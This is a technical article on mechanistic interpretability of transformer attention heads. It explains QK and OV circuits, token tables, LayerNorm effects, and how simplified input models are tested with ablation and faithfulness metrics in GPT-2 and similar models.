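# Simplified input models of attention heads in transformer circuit analysis

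## What an attention head reads and what a simplified input leaves out

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a neural network's weights and internal activations, what algorithm the network runs. In transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, much of this work concerns attention heads, small components that move information from one position in a text to another. What a head does depends on its weights, which are fixed after training, and on the vectors it receives, which change with every text. To work out a head's behaviour from its weights, researchers can replace the real input vector with a simplified one, called an input model. The simplest is the vector for a single word, and more elaborate ones add some of what the earlier layers would have contributed.

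### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, is still a standard test case in interpretability research. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and its embedding matrix, $W_E$, holds a vector of 768 numbers for each one. The model looks up the vector for every token in the text and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

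From then on, each position carries one running vector, the residual stream. Attention layers and MLP layers alternate, and each computes an output from the stream and adds it back in. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the stream into one number per vocabulary token, the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

An attention layer consists of several heads (GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each). Programmers usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own output matrix and adding up the products, so one can study each head alone. Their paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, from the AI company Anthropic, set out most of the algebra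 in this field. Heads are the only components that carry information between positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix.

Since layers only ever add to the stream, the vector at position $i$ is an exact sum at every depth:

$$x_i = e_i + p_i + \sum_{\text{earlier heads}} a_i^{h} + \sum_{\text{earlier MLPs}} m_i^{l}$$

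Here $e_i$ is the token's embedding, $p_i$ the position vector, $a_i^h$ the output of head $h$ at that position and $m_i^l$ the output of the MLP in layer $l$. For example, head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero) has 120 heads and 10 MLPs in earlier layers, so with the embedding and the position vector its input has 132 parts, not counting constant bias vectors. Many models have no position term because they use rotary encoding, which introduces position when the head compares two vectors, without adding it to the residual stream.

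### The attention score as a sum of pairs

A head reads the residual stream in three places. On the query side it reads the position that attends. On the key side it reads each position that could receive attention, to decide how well it matches. On the value side it reads those same positions again, for the content it will copy. Three matrices do the reading, each of which shrinks the stream to a short vector of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers (64 in GPT-2 Small):

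$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by a constant:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The query and key matrices affect the attention score only through their product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit. The score is bilinear in the two stream vectors, meaning it is linear in each when the other is held fixed. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) notes that the rank of this product is at most $d_{\text{head}}$, which is far below the width of the stream. A head in GPT-2 Small can therefore respond to at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions on either the query or the key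 side.

Now put the sum into the score. If the query-side vector is a sum of $n$ parts $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and the key-side vector a sum of $n$ parts $w_1, \dots, w_n$, bilinearity lets every part on one side meet every part on the other:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{a=1}^{n} \sum_{b=1}^{n} u_a^\top W_{QK}\, w_b$$

The double sum has $n^2$ terms. With 132 parts on each side, one score of head 10.7 splits into 17,424 terms. This step is exact, and the parts don't have to be the model's own components. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the same double sum over pairs of learned features, with extra terms for the biases.

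The simplest useful case is an input with two parts, word plus position, as in the first layer of BERT, an earlier Google language model. In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) expanded that layer's attention score into four terms: word–word, word–position, position–word and position–position. When they plotted the terms for a batch of sentences, the two mixed ones looked close to uniform.

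Uniform terms matter less than their size suggests, because of the step that follows. Softmax turns the scores from one query into attention weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

A term that adds the same number to every score in the row has no effect on attention, however large it is, because it cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax. The product of the query with a constant key bias therefore drops out, since it does not depend on $j$, but the product of a constant query bias with the key does depend on $j$ and stays.

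### What the head writes

Once the attention weights are known, the rest is simpler. The head averages the value vectors with those weights and multiplies by its output matrix $W_O$:

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij} \sum_{b=1}^{n} W_{OV}\, w_{j,b}$$

The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, and $w_{j,b}$ is part $b$ of the stream at position $j$. Each source position contributes $n$ terms to the head's output, compared with $n^2$ for the score, because $W_{OV}$ multiplies only one stream vector. Multiplying a term by $W_U$ gives its direct effect on the logits, up to the normalisation described below.

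This linearity holds for a given attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately by imagining that the model is run twice, first to record where every head attends and then with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the output of an attention-only model is a linear function of the tokens.

### Why the parts do not reduce to tokens

If we ignore position, the residual stream entering the first attention layer contains only token embeddings. The attention score between two positions then depends only on their tokens, as $e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j$, and one can compute it for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. The question is how far into the network this method still works.

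If the earlier layers contain only attention, we can expand a head's input back to token embeddings. An earlier head's output is a weighted sum of residual stream vectors multiplied by a matrix. If we hold that head's attention pattern fixed, we can replace each of those vectors with the sum that makes it up, and repeat until we reach token embeddings. Elhage and colleagues did this for two-layer models without MLPs. Even there, the terms include the earlier heads' attention patterns, which depend on the text.

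The substitution stops at MLP layers because they apply a nonlinear function to their input. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses a common description of attention and MLP layers, in which both compare their input with a set of keys to get scores, pass the scores through a nonlinear function, and use the results as weights on a set of values. An MLP's scores are linear in its input, but applying the nonlinear function to a sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each term and adding. ReLU, for instance, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Applying it to $1$ and $-1$ separately and adding the results gives $1 + 0 = 1$, while applying it to their sum gives $0$. An MLP's output at a position therefore depends jointly on the token there and on everything that earlier heads have brought in, and there is no general way to say which share belongs to the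 token. Elhage and colleagues estimate that MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so this gap is not small.

The 132-part sum for head 10.7 is still exact. The trouble is that 130 of its parts can depend on the whole preceding text.

### LayerNorm

The other obstacle is one that the formulas so far have left out. Before each layer reads the stream, the model normalises the vector:

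$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma(x)$ their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, one of which rescales each entry while the other shifts it. Most of this one can tidy away. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix $C$. Rescaling by $\gamma$ is multiplication by a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$. So for a layer that reads with weights $W$ and bias $b$,

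$$W\,\text{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,(W \Gamma C)\, x + (W\beta + b)$$

and one can fold $\Gamma$, $C$ and $\beta$ into new weights and a new bias once and for all. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, go a step further and hold $\sigma$ constant, which makes the whole operation linear apart from the added bias.

But $\sigma$ varies with the entire stream vector, so every part of the sum affects the scale of every other part. Ignoring biases, the score after folding is the earlier double sum divided by $\sigma_i \sigma_j$. The query's scale $\sigma_i$ is the same for all scores in a row, so it makes attention sharper or flatter but cannot change which key scores highest. The key's scale $\sigma_j$ differs between keys, so it can reorder them. It also scales each source position's contribution on the value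 side.

Interpretability researchers mostly freeze the LayerNorm scale. Stefan Heimersheim's *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) states that without some approximation of LayerNorm, a transformer does not split well into separate paths. The size of the error that freezing introduces is harder to determine. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured it at the last LayerNorm before the unembedding. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the scale frozen to the change in that logit when they removed the head's output and let the scale adjust. Over 1,000 sequences, the two differed by 49% of the average effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), which is a large error. This result concerns the model's output, and the error in an attention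 score at a middle layer may be larger or smaller.

The same team retrained GPT-2 models to run with a fixed scale in place of each LayerNorm, which raised loss by 0.03 to 0.1 on a filtered test set. They had to replace the LayerNorms one at a time, because replacing them all at once damaged the model irreparably. GPT-2 models can therefore learn to work with a fixed scale, but it is a poor description of the GPT-2 that OpenAI trained. It is least accurate at the first token of a text, where the stream vector in GPT-2 Medium grows to nearly ten times its length elsewhere. In more than half of the heads, that token received at least 30% of all attention.

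### Why anyone simplifies, and what they assume

The real input to a late head depends on all the text up to that point, and there are too many possible texts to list. Researchers can run the model on a sample, but rare tokens hardly appear in it, and a pattern that holds there may fail elsewhere. An input model that depends on only one token avoids the need to sample. Putting it through a head's QK or OV circuit for every token in the vocabulary gives a token table, a matrix with one row and one column per token. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, but it covers every pair of tokens and can be computed without any text.

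The simplified vector leaves out part of the real one, possibly most of it. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, found that the average length of the stream vector grows more than a hundredfold through the layers of GPT-2, and that the vectors before and after the first layer are nearly at right angles. Measured by length, the original embedding is therefore a small part of what a late head reads. But length is only a rough guide to influence, because a head that reads 64 dimensions out of 768 may pick up the embedding and little else. This has to be measured for each head.

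Input models differ in which of the following they assume, and often assume different things on the query, key and value sides.

- One token's information per position. The vector tells the head about a single token and nothing more. This need not be the token that stands at that position. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, a study of head 10.7, take as the query the unembedding vector of a token that the model is about to predict.
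- No context. The vector at a position is the same whatever the surrounding text. An embedding fits this. The predicted token that McDougall and colleagues use does not, since the prediction comes from the context. The effective embedding, the first MLP layer's response to a token on its own, fits too, because the researcher has switched off the attention that would have let other tokens in.
- Fixed normalisation scale. The researcher sets $\sigma$ to a constant, to its recorded value on some text, or to whatever the simplified vector itself would give. These choices can disagree by a lot at the first token.
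- Fixed earlier attention. Earlier heads keep the attention patterns recorded on a given text, and their outputs become linear in what they read. This lets a researcher trace composition, where a later head reads what an earlier one wrote, but it hides any change in the input that works by redirecting the earlier head.
- Few relevant sources. The head attends to one position, or a handful, so that a single column of an OV table describes most of what it writes. McDougall and colleagues state this outright as the setting of their OV analysis. For a head that spreads its attention over fifty positions, each column accounts for a small fraction of the output.

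### Two keys, four terms

An invented example shows how the omissions work. A head is choosing between keys A and B. We split the residual stream on both the query and key sides into the token's embedding and everything else, which we call context. Each key's score then has four terms, which we name with the query's part first. The scores are already normalised and divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.

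| Score term | Key A | Key B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| token–token | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| token–context | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| context–token | 0.3 | 1.4 | −1.1 |
| context–context | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

A and B have the same total score, so the real head gives each key half of its attention. An input model made of token embeddings keeps only the top row, where A's score is 1.0 higher than B's. The simplified head therefore puts $e^{1.0}/(e^{1.0}+1) \approx 73\%$ of its attention on A and 27% on B.

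The last column accounts for the whole error. The token-only answer would have been exact if the three missing terms had added the same amount, however large, to both keys. Together they add 1.0 more to B than to A, which cancels the 1.0 advantage that the token–token term gives A.

A more realistic input does not always give a more accurate result. Restoring the context on the key side alone gives the second row, where the gap widens to 1.4 and the split moves to about 80/20, further from the truth than before. Restoring it on the query side alone gives the third row, with a gap of −0.1 and a split of about 48/52. In this example, nearly all of the useful missing information was on the query side, which nobody could have known from the top row.

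A wrong scale can cause a similar error even with all four terms included. If the true $\sigma$ for key B is 1.5 times the value the researcher assumed, B's real score is 2.0 rather than 3.0. The full sum with the wrong scale predicts a tie, but the real head splits its attention 73/27 in favor of the other key.

An error in attention also causes an error in what the head writes. Suppose the OV circuit raises some logit by 1 when the head attends fully to A and lowers it by 1 when the head attends fully to B. The real head splits its attention evenly between them, so it leaves that logit unchanged. The token-only version raises it by 0.46, even though it describes the OV circuit entirely correctly.

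## Testing a simplified input against the real head

In the two-key example, the error was easy to see because the true scores were next to the simplified ones. For a real head, the error has to be measured, and the available tests differ in how much of the model they use. The test that takes the least compute needs only the weights. The most demanding test puts the simplified vector into the running model and compares the outputs.

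### Reading the table, then checking it on text

A hypothesis about a head usually implies where the large entries of its token table should lie. If a head attends to earlier copies of the current token, each diagonal entry, which pairs a token with itself, should be the largest in its row. The diagonal rank is that entry's position in the row, counting from the largest. If the row for "cat" has 2.1 for "cat" itself, 2.4 for "cats", 0.3 for "dog" and −1.0 for "the", the diagonal rank is 2 because only "cats" has a larger entry. Researchers report the median rank over the vocabulary, or the share of tokens with rank 1. For a head that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, they count from the most negative entry instead.

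Ranks omit the margins between entries, which determine how softmax divides attention. An entry that leads its row by 0.01 gives its token about 1% more attention than the runner-up, and one that leads by 5 gives it 148 times as much, yet both have rank 1. The table also counts a very rare token as heavily as "the". And because the test doesn't use the head's actual input vector, a head can have perfect ranks even if its attention on real text depends mostly on something the simplified input leaves out.

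The next step is to run the model on text and check whether the table predicts what the head does. McDougall and colleagues collected pairs of positions where head 10.7 gave the source token more than 10% of its attention, and ranked that token among those whose logits the head lowered. It was in the top ten for 78% of pairs, compared with 85% of tokens in the table. This tests only the OV circuit, because it uses only pairs where the head already attends to the source token.

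To check the QK circuit, one can apply softmax to the table's scores for the tokens in a text and compare the resulting pattern $\hat A$ with the recorded pattern $A$. Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference:

$$\text{TV}(A, \hat A) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |A_j - \hat A_j|$$

For a real pattern of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a predicted one of (0.5, 0.35, 0.15), the differences are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The distance is half their sum, 0.10, which means the prediction puts a tenth of the attention in the wrong place. The distance runs from 0 to 1, but a small value doesn't always indicate a good prediction. If both patterns put at least 90% of their attention on the first token, as some heads do, the distance cannot exceed 0.10, however poor the prediction is for the rest of the text.

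### Projection and substitution

A projection test starts from the real input and throws away everything that the input model leaves out. If $u$ is the simplified vector for the token at position $j$, the researcher replaces the stream vector $x_j$ with its component along $u$ and recomputes the attention:

$$\hat x_j = \frac{x_j^\top u}{u^\top u}\, u$$

The usual measure is the change in attention probability at a chosen position. If a token received 0.30 of the attention before and 0.18 after, the change is −0.12. Researchers tend to choose the positions that received the most attention, which biases the result towards decreases because these positions have more room to fall than to rise. However, the test is lenient in one respect, because the coefficient of $u$ comes from the real vector, so context can still affect the score by making that component longer or shorter.

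Substitution removes this leak. The researcher computes the simplified vector without looking at the real one, feeds it to the head, lets the rest of the model run, and compares the new next-token distribution $\hat\pi$ with the original $\pi$. The standard comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_t \pi_t \ln(\pi_t/\hat\pi_t)$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. A small divergence on its own means little, since some heads barely affect the output whatever one feeds them. McDougall and colleagues therefore divide by the divergence that results from ablating the head completely:

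$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{partial}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{full}}}$$

With average divergences of 0.0231 for the simplified head and 0.10 for the disabled head, the effect explained is $1 - 0.0231/0.10 = 76.9\%$. It is negative if the simplified head changes the output more than disabling the head does.

Loss recovered has the same form, with the model's prediction loss in place of the divergence:

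$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simplified}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

If the intact model has a loss of 3.00, the ablated one 3.10 and the simplified one 3.02, the hypothesis recovers 80% of the loss added by ablation. A simplified loss of 2.99 would give 110%, and 3.12 would give −20%. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that a similar ratio can exceed 1 because the omitted parts, on balance, made the right answer less likely.

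KL divergence and loss can disagree because any change in the output raises KL divergence, while a change that happens to help lowers the loss. If the simplified head raises the loss by 0.1 on one token and lowers it by 0.1 on the next, the average change is zero and the loss recovered is 100%. Averaging the absolute changes instead prevents this cancellation and can give a very different score. One ablation of head 10.7 scores 76.9% on KL divergence, 82% on net loss and 45% on absolute change in loss.

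### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far need a formula for the simplified vector. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a claim about which information a head uses without specifying how the vector encodes it. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues write a hypothesis as a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph of what the model supposedly computes, and a mapping from the simpler graph to the model's graph. In their example, if component A of a small network checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, its activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4).

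The algorithm makes every swap of this kind that the hypothesis allows. It works backwards from the output. For each component that the hypothesis treats as important, it randomly picks another input on which the supposed variable has the same value, and takes the activation from there. For components treated as irrelevant, it picks any input. It repeats this down to the bottom of the network, so a single run mixes activations from many texts. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should hardly change.

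To test the claim that an attention head's key side depends only on the current token, a researcher can take the key-side vector for "dog" from any other text containing "dog". A researcher can also test a specific formula this way, by splitting the real vector into the formula's estimate and a residual, keeping the estimate, and swapping in the residual from another text. Chan and colleagues consider this more informative than substituting the estimate alone, which sets the residual to zero. The swapped residual also has a realistic size, so the normalisation scale stays close to its usual value.

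Chan and colleagues tried the method on a network that checks whether parentheses balance, and on induction heads (heads that continue a repeated sequence). They found that the induction heads use more sources of information than the simple account includes. They warn that a wrong hypothesis can pass the test, particularly if the swaps happen to break a correlation that would have exposed it, so they recommend having someone search for such cases. The method also lets researchers rewrite the model's graph into any form that gives the same outputs, and Chan and colleagues count this freedom among its biggest theoretical problems. They measure loss recovered against a baseline with shuffled labels, but describe it as an arithmetic aid that means little as a fraction.

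Causal scrubbing is a hard standard to meet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that satisfying just one of the method's two conditions was much harder than passing a mean-ablation test, even in models trained specifically to be easy to interpret.

### Choices that change the score

Every score of the form "one minus a ratio" depends on what the researcher substitutes for the removed part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the options: zero, the average activation (mean ablation), the activation from another text (resampling ablation), a constant tuned to keep the loss low, or noise added to the token embeddings. Zero is arbitrary because a component may never output anything close to it. Mean ablation and resampling ablation both preserve whatever is the same in the activations across all the sampled texts, and resampling also preserves their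 normal spread.

The choice of ablation affects what counts as explained. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a toy transformer with a head that takes only position information from its input. Position vectors are the same in every text, so the head's connection to its input looks unnecessary under resampling ablation, which leaves those vectors unchanged, but essential under zero ablation, which removes them. Both results are valid, and a researcher has to decide whether knowing the position is part of the behaviour to explain. The same decision arises for an input model that leaves position out.

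LayerNorm raises a choice on both sides of the head. At its input, suppose that the simplified vector is a tenth as long as the real one. With a recomputed scale, normalisation stretches it back to full length. With the recorded scale, it stays short on every key, and a score gap of 3.0 between two keys becomes 0.3, which turns a 95/5 split of attention into 57/43. Downstream, the final LayerNorm rescales all logits when the head's output changes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect for a head with no later layers:

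$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

$S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after ablation, and DE is the head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit. If the logit is 10, the direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and the scale ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$, although the head contributed 0.5. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, resampling ablation gave a ratio above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and zero ablation did so on all of them.

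A direct-effect score holds the later layers fixed, so it misses any effect the head has through later components. A total-effect score includes those effects because it recomputes the later layers, but it also includes any response of those layers to the test itself.

It also matters which side of the head the researcher replaces. In the two-key example, restoring the context on the key side alone made the result worse, so good scores for the query, key and value sides separately do not guarantee a good score for all three together. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) reports how much the sides can differ. The experiment gave Pythia-410M prompts containing two symbols in varying numbers, and transferred parts of selected heads' activity between prompts with different counts. In three of four symbol orderings, changing only what the heads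 wrote reproduced the shift in the model's answer with a score of 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, while changing only where they attended scored 0.12 to 0.35. In the fourth ordering, changing where they attended scored higher, at 0.72 against 0.61. In the first three orderings, an input model could therefore pass an output test even if it got the QK circuit badly wrong.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the result. Suppose the correct answer leads by 4.0 logits on one prompt and 0.1 on another in the original model, and by 3.0 and 0.3 in the simplified model. Dividing the simplified model's average lead by the original's gives 80%. Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives 188%, because the second prompt counts as 300%.

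### Published scores under different choices

Most studies that have measured this sensitivity concern circuits, which are sets of components that researchers credit with a behaviour. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when researchers ablate everything else. The calculation is the same for input models, so the studies' warnings very likely apply to them too, though the effects may differ in size.

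In October 2026, Li and colleagues reran their tests with eight ways of replacing the heads' outputs. Across four orderings of the symbols, the lowest share of the effect that ablation removed ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, below the team's pass mark of 0.85. *Circuit Condensation* (August 2026) reports a more extreme case. Its circuits take ablated activations from an altered prompt. When mean ablation was used instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation dropped to an accuracy of 0.00, while a third still reached 0.92. Sensitivity to the ablation method seemed to grow with the number of connections cut, and an input model that replaces all three sides of many heads at once would cut many connections.

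*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two directions of the same test, which are inserting a component's activation from an altered text into a run on the normal text, and inserting its normal activation into a run on the altered text. When the texts differed by a single word, as in choosing between singular and plural verbs, the two directions ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). In the indirect object identification task, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the altered text replaced the names with unrelated ones, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. The paper proves that the discrepancy is bounded by how far the swap moves the component, how much the rest of the model's activity differs between the texts, and how curved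 the later computation is. So the further a simplified vector is from the real one, the more its score can depend on the rest of the model's activity.

The choice of texts also adds noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scored the same circuit on two random resamples of the same test set. The typical gap between the two scores was 5.6 percentage points. In one case it was about 122 points, because the ablated model did almost as well as the intact one, which left the denominator close to zero. Effect explained has the same weakness for any head that hardly influences the output. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the exact causal score of a single connection in GPT-2 Small varied widely between prompts of the same kind, and that rerunning the search on resampled or paraphrased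 prompts produced quite different circuits.

In the earliest of these studies, Miller and colleagues varied the method used to test the published circuit for the indirect object task, which had scored 87%. The score rose when they cut individual connections instead of whole components, and fell when they resampled instead of averaging. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

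### When a good score misleads

Later components can compensate for damage to an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers and saw other layers compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have trained it to compensate. Rushing and Nanda measure this self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. The final LayerNorm may account for around 30% of self-repair, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

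In GPT-2 Small, three heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name in the indirect object task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When they froze the backup heads at their normal outputs, the lead dropped by a further 0.57.

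Later components can partly compensate for a simplified head's errors, which can inflate the input model's score. Suppose that, without this compensation, simplifying the head would cause a divergence of 0.05 and fully ablating it would cause 0.10, so the input model explains 50% of the head's effect. If later components reduce both divergences by 0.03, to 0.02 and 0.07, the score rises to 71% even though the simplified head is unchanged. Comparing attention patterns and the head's own output avoids this problem because later components don't affect either one. Rushing and Nanda also advise freezing LayerNorm and avoiding zero ablation.

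Averages can also hide large errors on a few texts. If the total variation distance is 0.01 on 98 texts and 0.80 on the other two, the mean is only 0.026. For the indirect object circuit, Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness varied by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of prompts, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but failed to match it on many individual prompts. Medians, quartiles and results on the worst few texts reveal failures that a single percentage hides.

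Finally, a measure may give high scores to almost anything, so a score needs to be compared with cases where it ought to be low. When McDougall and colleagues applied the two halves of their test for head 10.7 to other late heads in GPT-2 Small, many of those heads also scored above 50%, although the hypothesis was not about them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit does better than all 100. For an input model, the equivalent controls are to run the same test on heads that the hypothesis does not describe, and on the same head with the simplified vectors shuffled between tokens.

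## Token embeddings as the whole input

The simplest input model replaces the residual stream at each position with that position's token embedding. In one small class of transformers, this loses nothing because the token embedding is a head's only input. Elhage and colleagues worked out that case in full, and later work on token tables builds on their algebra.

### The two token tables

Take a model with one attention layer and no MLP, LayerNorm, biases or position vectors. Write the token at position $i$ as a one-hot vector $t_i$, a column of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. Its embedding is then $W_E t_i$, and the attention score becomes

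$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top \left(\frac{W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) t_j = t_i^\top\, T_{QK}\, t_j$$

The matrix $T_{QK}$ is the attention table. Each row corresponds to an attending token and each column to a token that may receive attention, so the two one-hot vectors select a single entry.

The output table comes from following a value vector to the logits. After the only layer, the stream at position $i$ holds the token's own embedding plus what the heads wrote, so

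$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, \underbrace{W_U W^h_{OV} W_E}_{T^h_{OV}}\, t_j$$

Each column of $T_{OV}$ corresponds to a source token and gives the amount that full attention to that token would add to each logit. The first term, the direct path, skips attention and depends only on the current token, so it can only help predict which tokens tend to follow that one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

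The tables are exact for this model on any text. But because of the softmax, a single entry of $T_{QK}$ does not determine an attention weight, and entries from different rows are not comparable.

Some of the conditions can be relaxed. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained add position vectors only when computing queries and keys, so $T_{OV}$ doesn't need to include position. $T_{QK}$ does leave out relevant position information, and a few of their heads attended mainly by relative position. The first LayerNorm causes no error if the stream contains only the embedding, because each embedding can be normalised in advance. This doesn't work for the last LayerNorm, which acts on a sum.

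To read the tables together, one picks a source token, finds the tokens that attend to it most strongly in $T_{QK}$, and looks up the tokens it promotes in $T_{OV}$. The result is what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, which consists of an earlier source token, the current token, and the next token. Many of the skip-trigrams they found were forms of copying. For example, their tokenizer stores " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and promote "alph".

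The split into two tables also explains some of the model's mistakes. If a head makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay", the model gets "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" right. But it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because the output table does not depend on which token is attending.

### Copying scores

A head copies if attending to a token raises that token's logit. The diagonal of $T_{OV}$ contains these effects, and Elhage and colleagues found that its entries were strongly skewed toward positive values in their one-layer model. They preferred to summarize copying with eigenvalues, which also capture copying within a group of related tokens.

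An eigenvector of $T_{OV}$ is a weighted combination of tokens that the table turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. Suppose an eigenvector has positive weights on plural nouns and negative weights on singular ones. A positive eigenvalue then means that attending to plurals promotes plurals and attending to singulars promotes singulars. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, gives the formula for the usual one-number summary:

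$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score is 1 when all nonzero eigenvalues are positive real numbers, −1 when all are negative, and near 0 for a random matrix. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator, but their full absolute values count in the denominator. For example, Adhikari reports one table with eigenvalues of about −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i. They add up to −0.6 and their absolute values add up to 10.8, so the score is −0.6/10.8, or about −0.06.

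The calculation takes little compute even for a vocabulary of 50,000, because the nonzero eigenvalues of $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ are the same as those of $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 by 64 for a typical head. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copied to a significant degree.

A high score does not prove that a head copies every token, as an invented table with two tokens shows:

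| | Attending to A | Attending to B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in A's logit | +4 | +3 |
| Change in B's logit | −2 | −1 |

The eigenvalues are 2 and 1, so the score is a perfect 1. Yet this head promotes A whichever token it attends to, and lowers B even when it attends to B. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries (here, 3), so a positive sum guarantees copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence that should still be checked against the table. They also saw heads in somewhat larger models that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, a kind of copying that the diagonal captures poorly.

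### Reading deep models through the vocabulary

One can compute both tables for any head in any transformer, but past the first layer there is no guarantee that the head reads anything like an embedding. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, gave an argument for doing it anyway. It starts from an earlier finding that multiplying a mid-layer stream vector by the unembedding matrix often gives a readable ranking of tokens. Call this ranking $\hat x = W_U x$, and let $G$ be a matrix that undoes the multiplication, so that $G\hat x = x$. Then

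$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \hat x_i^\top \left(G^\top W_{QK}\, G\right) \hat x_j$$

The matrix in brackets is again a vocabulary-by-vocabulary table. Here the input at each position is a weighted mixture of tokens, and the actual token at that position does not necessarily have the largest weight.

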